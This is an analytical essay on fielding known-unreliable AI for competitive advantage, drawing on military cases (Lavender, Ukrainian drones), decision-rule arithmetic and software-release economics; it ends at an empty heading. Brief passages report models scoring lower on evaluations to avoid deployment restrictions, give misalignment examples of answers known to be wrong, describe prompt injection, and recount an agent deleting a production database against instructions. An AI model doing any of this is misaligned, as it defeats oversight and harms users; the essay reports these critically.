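# Deliberately fielding unreliable AI systems as a competitive strategy

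## What does it mean to field AI that is known to be unreliable?

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, wrote to senior Pentagon leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The sentence is from the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. It raises a question for companies as well as armies: when does the risk that a rival will get there first make it rational to use an AI system that is known to fail often?

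Fielding technology known to be unreliable is a practice older than AI. Armies have sent new weapons to the front before the weapons worked well, and software firms routinely sell programs with defects they know about. The owner of an AI system has more places to look for the defect, because the system includes more than a trained model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts the data, software, tools, memory and human overseers as parts of it. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though no single component seems to have failed.

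Fielding a system means putting it into real use, where its failures have real consequences. For commercial products, this is usually called release. The failure rate is how often a system fails to do its job, per use or per unit of time, under stated conditions. Known unreliability is a failure rate that the deployer (the firm or government that fields the system) knew, or had good evidence of, before fielding. A first-mover advantage is a gain from acting before rivals that they cannot fully win back later. For example, an army that surprises its enemy with a new weapon has a first-mover advantage only if the enemy cannot recover the lost ground even after copying the weapon.

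### What a failure rate leaves out

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. News about AI failures usually lacks at least one of these. Air Canada's chatbot clearly failed when it misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many conversations it handled. A thousand such errors would be 10% of ten thousand conversations but 0.01% of ten million.

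Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) each succeed in 90% of attempts. The steady agent always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the other one. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. The steady agent scores 1, since each *p* is either 1 or 0. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and its chance of doing the same task correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A deployer who has found out which tasks the steady agent fails can give those to a person, but can't do this with the erratic agent because any of its attempts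 might fail.

Whether an unreliable system is acceptable also depends on whether a person checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their errors because a person reviews the code before it takes effect, whereas a customer-service bot's answer is final. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable when it acts on its own.

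The expected harm per use of an unreliable system is its failure rate times the average harm of a failure, so the same failure rate can matter little in one use and a great deal in another. If a tenth of the sentences in a draft translation are wrong, a reviser who reads every sentence anyway loses a few minutes. The same error rate in choosing targets for attack can get the wrong people killed. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call into Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on their resemblance to known militants. According to unnamed intelligence officers, the army knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate. At one point its list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people; if the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The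 officers said they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man, and that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 bystander deaths per strike on a junior operative.

Meyer could not verify these accounts, and the Israeli army disputes them. It denies using AI to identify terrorists and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Two Israeli academics whose argument appears in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describe the output of such tools as a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine each recommendation. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much checking took place between the system's output and a strike. A 10% error rate in that output might do little harm if the checking was thorough, but if it took seconds, most of the errors went through.

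The people on the list and those living near them would have borne almost all the harm from a wrong entry. The deployer's share of the loss was small, at least in lives, which is one reason the deployer's own view of a tolerable error rate does little to settle what rate is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who wanted engineers to quantify risks and society to decide which to accept. US civil aviation has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. AI has no comparable threshold, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have cited an arms race with China to justify setting laxer thresholds of their own.

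One could reply that human analysts also pick wrong targets, so AI systems should be compared with them rather than with a standard of zero errors. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick, arguing that AI systems fail in ways distinctly and unpredictably different from people. That seems too strong when a machine replaces a person at the same task under the same checks, since the deployer needs to know which of the two errs more. Their objection is more convincing when the machine works at a volume no human staff could match and the checks stay the same.

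### Why the rate is hard to know in advance

Past performance is a weaker guide to how often an AI system will fail than to how often a firm's lorries will break down, partly because the system can fail on inputs unlike those used in its training and testing. An image classifier, for example, may make mistakes when the lighting or background changes. An input can also be unfamiliar in ways no user would notice. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but has trouble with "end my plan". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even developers often cannot predict specific ways in which their models will fail, or show that a given failure will not occur.

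The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and a simulated customer-service desk. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected faults into the tools. Over those 24 months accuracy rose quickly, while the overall reliability score, designed to be independent of accuracy, improved only a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems as generally more reliable than a year earlier. Both findings can be true, because systems can fail less often while their failures remain just as hard to foresee. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, though, and the customer-service one had only 26 tasks left after the researchers dropped those with known errors.

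Whatever evidence a deployer has also becomes outdated. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, because results for the old configuration may not hold for the new one. A deployer that replaces its model every few months may never have a current failure rate for the system it is running.

A low failure rate in tests without an adversary is little guide to how a system will perform against someone trying to make it fail. Such tests use the mix of inputs that testers expect, whereas an adversary looks for the inputs the system handles worst. An input that defeats the system might occur by chance only once in a million uses, but an enemy who can produce it at will can cause the failure every time.

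All copies of a model share its flaws, so a hundred copies tend to misread the same document, while a hundred human clerks would misread different ones. Pan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model fail together, so an engineer cannot multiply their failure probabilities as if they were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning a single fault that disables many units at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that evidence of such failures among deployed AI agents is still thin.

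### Unreliability, misalignment and insecurity

A reliable AI system can still do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies causes of harm by who, if anyone, acts against the developer's intent. Nobody does so in a mistake, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI system acts against the developer's intent, for example by giving an answer that it knows is wrong but that withstands human scrutiny. (The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include biases that training has left in the model.) A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong aim, and it can even be highly reliable in the engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while working towards something its user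 never wanted.

Testing helps a deployer more with unreliable AI than with misaligned AI. DeepMind expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to reduce mistakes drastically. A misaligned system, however, can distort its own test results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. A deployer may therefore have a fair estimate of the risk of fielding an unreliable system, but its estimate for a misaligned one may be wrong in the direction that favours the system.

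Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to put a number on the distinction. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to settle on the same wrong outcome, and variance is how much the outcomes differ between attempts. Variance's share of the total error runs from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. This share rose as the models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were no more consistent than small models, and sometimes less. Hägele and colleagues read this as a sign that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. The measure is useful, but bias is a loose stand-in for misalignment, because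 a model that has learned a false date will give it every time without having a wrong aim.

Hegseth's memorandum does not define "alignment." If he meant it in the technical sense, he was accepting systems with the wrong aims. If he meant it more loosely, he was accepting systems that do not yet do everything their users want, which would include unreliable ones. He probably meant the looser sense, because the surrounding passage is about the speed of deployment, but the text does not confirm this.

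Insecurity is a weakness that lets an attacker make the system fail. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them follows them instead of its user's instructions. A system may make almost no errors with honest users and still leak their data to an attacker. Its failure rate then depends mostly on how many people attack it and how hard they try.

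### When a choice counts as deliberate

A case is evidence about deliberately fielding an unreliable system only if the deployer knew of the failures beforehand, could have waited, and went ahead for competitive reasons. Most failures of systems in use are not evidence about strategy, because the deployer did not knowingly accept them.

Knowledge matters because an organisation that does not know its system is unreliable is not making a trade-off by fielding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite software company Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, as one of several agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments. Taken alone, that incident is evidence of poor assessment. The freedom to wait matters because an army about to be defeated, or a firm about to run out of money, is not really choosing between fielding early and fielding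 late. The motive matters because organisations rush for many reasons unrelated to rivals, including budgets, promises and careers.

The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, is hard to classify. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recounts that schedule pressure led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect called vortex ring state. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The managers knew they had skipped tests but not what those tests would have shown, and Scharre says explicitly that the Defense Department never made a deliberate choice to accept the deaths in exchange for the aircraft. The case also lacks a competitive motive, since the programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

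A strict knowledge test would excuse any deployer who deliberately avoided finding out whether a system was unreliable. Scharre warns that institutions under pressure distort their own perception of risk, so the rush to deploy can itself produce sincere ignorance. The sensible standard is the evidence the deployer had at the time, including test results, internal warnings and waivers of requirements. Seventy missing tests are good evidence that a manager accepted uncertainty, but not that the manager knew the failure rate.

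The Israeli news site Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and arrived at the 90% figure before the army approved extensive use. If that is right, Lavender very clearly meets the knowledge test. The case on motive is weaker, because an officer described constant pressure to supply more targets, which is a wartime demand for volume rather than an attempt to field a technology before somebody else did. Whether the army could have waited depends on whether that means delaying use of the system or delaying the bombing.

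### Failing in trials and failing in use

In a trial, the operator looks for failures under conditions it has chosen, and nobody relies on the system to get a job done. Once the system is in use, somebody does rely on it and may learn of a failure only by suffering its effects. Both can cause harm, and people died in V-22 crashes while the aircraft was still in development.

Systems improve by failing in trials. Reliability engineers speak of reliability growth, in which testers find a fault, engineers correct it, and the next round of tests shows whether the failure rate has fallen. For AI, Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model or tightening its permissions as the equivalent of a repair. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) reports that seven companies began taking uncrewed vessels to sea in the summer of 2026 for testing by the US Navy. A breakdown there costs some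 money, but the builders learn from it. A high failure rate at this stage is not a sign of recklessness and may even mean that the tests are demanding enough.

Trials are harder to distinguish from actual use when they move into operations. The Department of War wants "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and feedback within days. There is a case for this, because some faults appear only in real use. But a system is in use, even if its deployment is called an experiment, if an operator acts on its output before anyone has checked it and the consequences fall on people outside the experiment.

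Failures in use can also help improve a system, if someone notices them and makes changes. A coding assistant's mistake often becomes apparent within minutes, when the program does not run. A wrongly chosen target is harder to discover, because there is no error message and the person best placed to report the mistake may be dead. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the reported 10% misidentification rate and notes that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in operation.

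## When does one actor gain by fielding a system before it is ready?

An actor with an unreliable system usually has to choose between fielding it now and spending some months fixing it first. Fielding it early gives the actor extra months of use and a better chance of beating a rival. It also causes more failures, though other people may suffer most of the harm.

### The decision rule

Suppose the alternative to fielding now is to wait *w* months. If using the system is worth *b* a month after running costs, fielding now gains the actor *bw*. If being first brings a prize worth *F*, and fielding now raises the actor's chance of winning it by *d*, the better chance is worth *dF* on average. On the other side, fielding now leads to *N* more failures than waiting would. Each failure does harm *L*, and the actor bears a fraction *s* of that harm, the deployer's share of the loss. Fielding now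 is the better choice for the actor if

*bw* + *dF* > *sLN*

In an invented example, a firm could wait six months (*w* = 6) to fix a system that would earn $2 million a month if fielded now (*b* = $2 million). Fielding it now would also raise the firm's chance of winning a $50 million prize by 30 percentage points (*F* = $50 million, *d* = 0.3). But it would cause eight extra failures that each do $5 million of harm (*N* = 8, *L* = $5 million). The firm would gain $12 million from use and $15 million from the better chance at the prize, or $27 million in total. The failures would do $40 million of harm. The firm therefore gains by fielding now if its share of the harm is below 27/40, or 0.675.

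Without a rival, *d* is zero, so the gain is only 12 and the threshold falls to 0.3. A firm that bears a fifth of the harm would field now with or without a rival, while one that bears half would do so only because of the rival. The rival faces a similar choice, and *d* depends on what it decides, so neither firm can treat *d* as fixed.

The 27 counts only the firm's gain. Much of the prize for being first may be money the rival would otherwise have won. If the whole prize is, the two firms together gain only 12 from early fielding, while the harm is 40. Fielding early can still be rational for the firm because it bears only part of that harm.

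*N* counts only the failures that fielding early adds, because whoever does the job while the firm waits also makes mistakes. If, over six months, the system would fail eight times and the clerks it replaces would make six equally harmful errors, *N* is 2. The extra harm is then 10, and the firm would field the system now even if it had to pay for all of that harm.

The prize and its effect on the decision are the hardest parts to estimate, whereas tests can at least inform a forecast of the failure rate. The people estimating the prize and its effect are often those who want to field the system early. Valuing the prize at 100 instead of 50 raises the estimated gain to 42, which is enough to justify fielding now even for a firm that pays for every failure.

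### Deployers who will not have to pay

A developer can bear a tiny share of the harm its system causes when that harm falls on strangers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer whose product may harm a whole population, including people who never use it. The developer releases the product if customers will pay more than the harm it expects to suffer itself. A planner acting for everyone would count the harm to all households. If the developer suffers as much as any single household, it bears about one ten-millionth of the total harm in a country of ten million households. Lawsuits and lost customers raise this share in practice, but the model includes neither unless a government adds them.

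Harm to customers is different, because customers who foresee it will pay less for the product. In the model, this lower price makes the developer bear the full loss. If customers overlook the harm, the price stays high and the developer has no reason to care. A company selling a faulty coding tool to professional programmers may therefore bear much of the loss, while one whose product helps fraudsters cheat third parties may bear almost none.

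Optimism about harm has much the same effect as bearing a low share of it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers expect less harm than the rest of society does. In the invented example, a firm that bears 90% of the harm faces a loss of 36 and should wait. If it expects five extra failures instead of eight, it estimates its loss at 22.5 and goes ahead. Making the firm bear all of the harm would not change its decision, since it would still expect to lose only 25.

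Disasters widen the gap between what a deployer risks and what everyone else risks, because the deployer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the firm bears half of the expected harm, or 20 of the 40. A 1% chance of a disaster causing 2,000 in harm adds 20 to the expected harm and 10 to the firm's part of it. The firm's expected loss rises to 30, which exceeds its gain of 27, so it does better to wait. But if the firm has only 100 to lose, rather than its full 1,000 share of the disaster, the disaster adds only 1 to its expected loss. That loss is then 21, so the firm gains by fielding the system. The disaster is as likely and as harmful as before, but its victims bear more of the harm.

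Lawyers call an actor judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full, which can weaken its incentive to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect. However, a firm near bankruptcy may spend freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to the people it harms. Trout notes that this matters less when the harm is rarer, so it gives little protection against an unlikely catastrophe.

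Rich actors can also escape the full cost of the harm they cause. A company may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, which Trout lists as a separate distortion. Foreign civilians can seldom make an army compensate them for harm, even if it has a large budget.

Trout assessed whether AI companies were judgment-proof by considering a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, but several start-ups probably could not. OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether its investors would put in more money. The assessment used the companies' finances in 2025, when some of the start-ups were growing fast, so the list of firms that couldn't pay has probably changed.

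Trout nevertheless concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main distortion, and doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. The race for market share looks more important. Rough arithmetic supports this. A 1% chance of owing $20 billion is an expected liability of $200 million. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. If being first was worth about that much, raising the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points was worth $300 million, more than the expected liability.

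That reasoning works for a disaster of about $20 billion, which Trout chose because insurers could cover it. A disaster costing $2 trillion would exceed the net assets of any company on the list. A 1% chance of it would mean $20 billion of expected harm, most of which no developer could pay. Limited liability therefore probably matters most for the worst outcomes, even if it has little effect on how companies treat ordinary ones.

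### When many cheap units beat a few good ones

When a failure loses little more than the unit itself, an actor may do better to field many unreliable units than to wait for reliable ones. If each unit succeeds 30% of the time and the units fail independently, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

Whether eight poor units are a better buy than one good unit depends on the job. In this example, the good unit succeeds 90% of the time and each poor unit 30%. If the aim is to destroy one particular bridge, it takes seven poor units to beat one good one, so they are the better buy only if each costs less than a seventh as much. If the aim is to hit as many targets as possible from a long list, three poor units score as many hits on average as one good unit, so they are the better buy if each costs less than a third as much.

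The failures must be nearly harmless, because on average between five and six of every eight such units fail. Someone must also be able to recognise a success, which is easy when the goal is to destroy a bridge. Eight answers to a medical question may include a correct one, but that is of little use to a doctor who cannot tell which it is.

The 94% depends on the units failing independently. Suppose instead that a shared fault disables all of them 40% of the time, an example of a common-cause failure. To keep each unit's overall success rate at 30%, let each succeed half the time when the fault is absent (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The chance of at least one success is now

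0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁸) ≈ 0.60

More units cannot raise the chance of success above 60%, because none of them works when the fault is present. A buyer who tested single units on different days would measure a 30% success rate in both cases and miss the difference. To find it, the buyer would have to test several units at once and see whether they tend to fail together.

Buying more than one design can raise the chance of at least one success without making any unit more reliable. With four units of each of two designs, and shared faults that occur independently in each design, that chance rises to 81%.

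### Attack drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has tried fielding many cheap units. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, more than 500 Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year by 2025. A pilot steers an FPV drone by watching video from its camera. If the enemy jams the radio link, the pilot loses control, often just before impact.

AI guidance can steer a drone over the last stretch of its flight without a link to its operator. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20% for manually controlled drones and 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, the same research found that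 one or two drones were often enough where eight or nine had been needed. One company's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

These numbers fit the case for cheap units fairly well. If drones fail independently, eight manual drones have a 57 to 83% chance of at least one hit, compared with 91 to 96% for two guided drones. Even if guidance doubled the price of a drone, the cost per hit would fall by at least 40%. An army that could afford only manual drones gained by buying them in bulk, and it gained more by adding imperfect AI as soon as it could.

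The guided drones fail 20 to 30% of the time, while the drones they replaced failed 80 to 90% of the time. Measured in missed targets, *N* is negative, and the decision rule favours early fielding whatever share of the loss the deployer bears. But the 70 to 80% success rate does not measure how often a drone hits the wrong person or vehicle. CSIS describes the precision as not very high, with Ukrainian forces expecting a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so *N* might be positive when measured in harm to bystanders.

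The evidence also has weaknesses. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in the results. The report summarises the improvement as three- to four-fold, but its own ranges imply anything from 3.5-fold to eight-fold.

National totals provide a rough check. In *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*, Osborne reports officials' claim that drones struck more than 800,000 targets in 2025. Dividing that by the 4.5 million FPV drones that factories produced gives about 18%, or one target for every five or six drones. The check is rough because the number produced is not the number launched, other kinds of drone also hit targets, and several drones may have hit the same target. Still, 18% is close to the range for manual drones and far below that for guided ones. Perhaps most of the drones Ukraine used that year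 had no AI guidance, or perhaps the guided ones did less well in general use than the interviews suggested.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that guidance has since come into large-scale use, on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), published in September 2026, reports an estimate by Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov that drones made 95% of battlefield strikes. This is good evidence that Ukraine found drones worth using, but it doesn't show how often their strikes succeeded.

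Jamming is a clear case of common-cause failure, because one jammer can cut off every drone using the affected frequencies. A commander who has just lost eight manual drones to jamming gains little by sending eight more, so the figures of 57 to 83% above are probably too high where jamming is heavy. Axe quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who left a Ukrainian drone team "a bit disillusioned" in early 2025 and complained that the drones were vulnerable to jamming. Axe thinks AI guidance has since largely solved that problem.

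AI guidance has shared faults of its own. *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), relays a warning that AI targeting often fails in cluttered surroundings, such as among trees, and sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles. Human operators double-check the target, but they must do so before jamming cuts the link.

Large numbers can also help in a way the simple calculation misses. A RUSI study, summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, found that about a tenth of Ukraine's long-range attack drones reach their targets when they saturate or break through Russian air defences. Those drones are not independent. A missile fired at one is not available for the next, so each extra drone improves the others' chances.

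An enemy that adapts to a design can counter every unit of it, so success rates don't last. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long-range drone that apparently surprised Russian defences in late 2024. Its effectiveness then fell steeply for a long time but showed signs of recovering by mid-2026.

RUSI has warned Western armed forces against copying Ukraine's heavy reliance on drones, according to Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*. Ukraine may still have chosen well, since it is a force with plenty of aircraft and artillery that has better alternatives to a drone that usually misses. Ukraine was also resisting an invasion and had little freedom to wait, so its experience is better evidence about the value of fielding many drones than about when to field them.

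### Waiting to learn, and learning by use

The decision rule assumes that the actor will eventually field the system. But during six months of waiting, the actor might learn that it should never field the system at all. That possibility makes waiting more valuable, especially if fielding is irreversible.

For the firm that bears half of the harm, leaving out the disaster, fielding now is worth 7 more than waiting by the rule (27 − 20). But suppose the system's value to the firm after the six months is equally likely to be a gain of 40 or a loss of 30. If the firm waits and finds out which it is, it fields only a good system, so waiting is worth 20 on average. If it fields now and cannot withdraw, it is exposed to both the later gain and the later loss, which average 5. Adding the 7 from going early brings the total to 12, so waiting is better by 8.

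Economists call the ability to wait a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) applies this idea to firms adopting AI and shows that more uncertainty makes waiting more attractive even if the average outcome stays the same. In the example, widening the possible outcomes to a gain of 60 or a loss of 50 leaves the value of fielding at 12 but raises the value of waiting from 20 to 30, because a firm that waits can still avoid the loss.

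Waiting has this advantage only if the firm learns something while it waits. Some faults appear only in use, and a firm that waits six months learns nothing about them. The table shows the advantage of fielding now over waiting, in millions of dollars, using the original gain of 40 or loss of 30.

| | Time or testing reveals the system's value | Only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can withdraw the system | +7 | +22 |
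| The firm cannot withdraw it | −8 | +7 |

Fielding now has an advantage of 22 because the firm can keep a good system and withdraw a bad one, which is worth 27 in all. A firm that waits without learning anything has to field the system later without knowing whether it is good, which is worth 5 on average. If a firm learns through use that its system is bad but can't withdraw it, the knowledge has no value and the advantage returns to 7.

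Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches similar conclusions for society as a whole. In the model, wider adoption makes any hidden harm more likely to be discovered. Suppose the damage from a harmful technology would be three times the benefit, and the future matters almost as much as the present. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one third. If adoption reveals the harm and can be reversed, the threshold rises to nearly one half. Gans also considers partial adoption. When adoption can't be reversed and the harm can be discovered only through use, an optimistic planner holds some adoption back, while a pessimistic one may permit a little in order to learn.

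Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach the more cautious conclusion that gradual adoption is best for society. They assume, as Gans points out, that people learn about the risks over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Under that assumption, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly.

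Tewari finds another reason why fast progress can favour delay. A firm that installs today's AI may have to rebuild much of its system to benefit from next year's. Leaving aside what the firm learns by using AI, faster progress favours waiting if the probability that later adoption will pay is greater than the fraction of future improvement that today's system can capture. If that probability is 80% and today's system would capture half of the improvement, faster progress gives the firm more reason to wait. Tewari's model leaves out rival firms, though, and a large enough prize for being first would outweigh the value of waiting.

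A limited release can provide some of the knowledge gained from a full release, with less harm. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the chance of learning something rises with the number of test users, but each additional user adds less than the one before. For example, if 10,000 users were certain to reveal the risks, 2,500 might have an even chance of doing so. Guerreiro and colleagues regard Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of such a release. Tewari also recommends a pilot if what the firm learns from it is worth more than it costs.

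Sam Altman has made a more general case for learning through release, saying of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". His argument is strongest for faults that depend on how large numbers of people behave, or on what an enemy does. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine's developers retrained publicly available models on their own combat data. No test range could have supplied the same data. The argument is much weaker for faults that an ordinary test would have found, such as the aerodynamic danger that the V-22 programme's 70 skipped tests would have examined.

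Altman's argument also requires that the developer can act on what it learns. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, though it can't reverse the harm already done. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't recall the copies. In both cases, customers may be the first to discover the faults, and so become testers whether or not they agreed to it.

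## Why do software firms sell products with known defects?

For decades, software firms have relied on their customers to find defects. Testing finds many defects in the first weeks and fewer later, so eventually another week of testing costs a firm more than it saves. Engineers and economists have modelled when that point comes and how it moves if the firm can repair its product after selling it. Their assumptions about repair are reasonable for ordinary programs but doubtful for AI.

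### When another week of testing no longer pays

In 1980 two software researchers, Okumoto and Goel, published a rule for when to stop testing, which Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) restate in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*. The rule assumes that a program starts with *a* defects and that testers find a constant fraction *k* of the remaining ones each week. By week *t* they have found

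*a*(1 − e^(−*kt*))

and *a*e^(−*kt*) defects are left. A repair costs *c*₁ before release and *c*₂ after it, so each defect that testers find saves the firm *c*₂ − *c*₁. Around week *T* they are finding *ak*e^(−*kT*) defects a week. The firm should stop when the saving from these has fallen to *c*₃, the cost of a week's testing:

*ak*e^(−*kT*)(*c*₂ − *c*₁) = *c*₃

Solving for *T* gives the release time:

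*T* = (1/*k*) ln[*ak*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃]

This version assumes that the program stays in service long enough for users to run into every defect the testers missed.

Suppose a program has 100 defects and testers find about a tenth of the remaining ones each week (*a* = 100, *k* = 0.1). A repair costs $1,000 before release and $6,000 afterwards, and testing costs $10,000 a week. The firm's total cost is lowest if it releases the program after 10 × ln 5, or about 16 weeks. It would then expect 20 defects to remain, although it may not know what they are. Testing and repairs would cost about $361,000, compared with about $566,000 if the firm tested for 46 weeks, until only one defect was left.

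If each week of delay also loses $15,000 in sales, waiting costs $25,000 a week instead of $10,000, and the firm does best to release after about 7 weeks, with 50 defects left. If it still tested for 16 weeks, it would spend or lose about $600,000, as much as it would have paid in repairs without any testing. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that if testing or delay is expensive enough, it is best not to test at all. In the example, this happens once a week's wait costs $50,000.

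The number of defects left at release is *c*₃/[*k*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)], which does not depend on how many there were at the start. Under this rule, sloppy programming delays the release but does not add defects to the released product. A program that started with 1,000 defects would need 39 weeks of testing instead of 16, but the firm would still release it with 20 left.

How long a firm tests its software depends heavily on the cost of late repairs. These usually cost about ten times as much as early ones, according to *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005). If a late repair in the example costs $10,000, the firm tests for 22 weeks and leaves 11 defects. If patches sent over the internet cut the cost to $3,000, it tests for 7 weeks and leaves 50, the same result as if it were losing $15,000 a week in sales.

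The cost *c*₂ includes harm to customers only if that harm costs the firm money, so the deployer's share of the loss matters here too. If each remaining defect also cost customers $5,000 that they could not recover, counting their loss would extend testing to 23 weeks and leave 10 defects. But customers also lose by waiting for a useful product, which favours an earlier release.

The rule is harder to use than to derive, because a firm has to estimate *a* and *k* during testing. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, say that most such formulas are unused or untested. They applied the rule to records of a real project with 397 faults, using invented costs and updating the estimates as faults came in. A firm that released the software when the formula first indicated it should would have paid 21% more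 than the lowest possible cost, because it would have stopped testing much too early. Waiting for another 20 updates would have cut the excess to about 5%. This is only one data set, but it suggests that a firm should not act on the first favourable estimate.

### One patch for every customer

A software firm can develop a patch once and send it to a million customers at almost no extra cost, whereas a carmaker that recalls a faulty part pays for each car it repairs. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled this difference and found that a larger market gives a software firm more reason to release a product early, with more bugs, and fix it afterwards. In their comparison, market size does not affect the quality of physical goods.

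Suppose an early release is worth $10 to each customer, but bugs do $4 of harm to each before the patch arrives. If customers foresee this, they will pay $6 extra for the early product. If the patch costs $1.2 million to develop, releasing early is worthwhile with more than 200,000 customers. If the product were physical and cost $8 per unit to repair, the firm would lose $2 on every customer, however many it had.

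Arora and colleagues find that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, even though its dissatisfied customers have nowhere else to go. The likely reason is that a monopolist keeps prices high by selling to fewer people, and having fewer customers gives it less reason to release early. It also cannot usually charge customers for everything they would gain by having the product sooner.

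The 2003 working-paper version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang, adds a second firm to the model. The firm whose product offers customers more value then always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get to use it sooner and the firm invests more in patches. Since the monopolist enters too late, entering somewhat earlier is good for customers. A buggy release therefore doesn't by itself show that competition made a firm release too soon. This argument is much weaker if the bugs harm people who never buy the product.

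Many firms now run software on their own servers and sell access to it, which is also how most people use AI models. Such a firm bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) finds that the firm selling access nevertheless does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. That firm also earns a larger profit. Bearing more of the loss could still make a firm more careful, because selling access changes the firm's income as well as its costs. But making a firm pay for more of its failures may not delay a release if the same change makes an early release more profitable.

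### Users as testers

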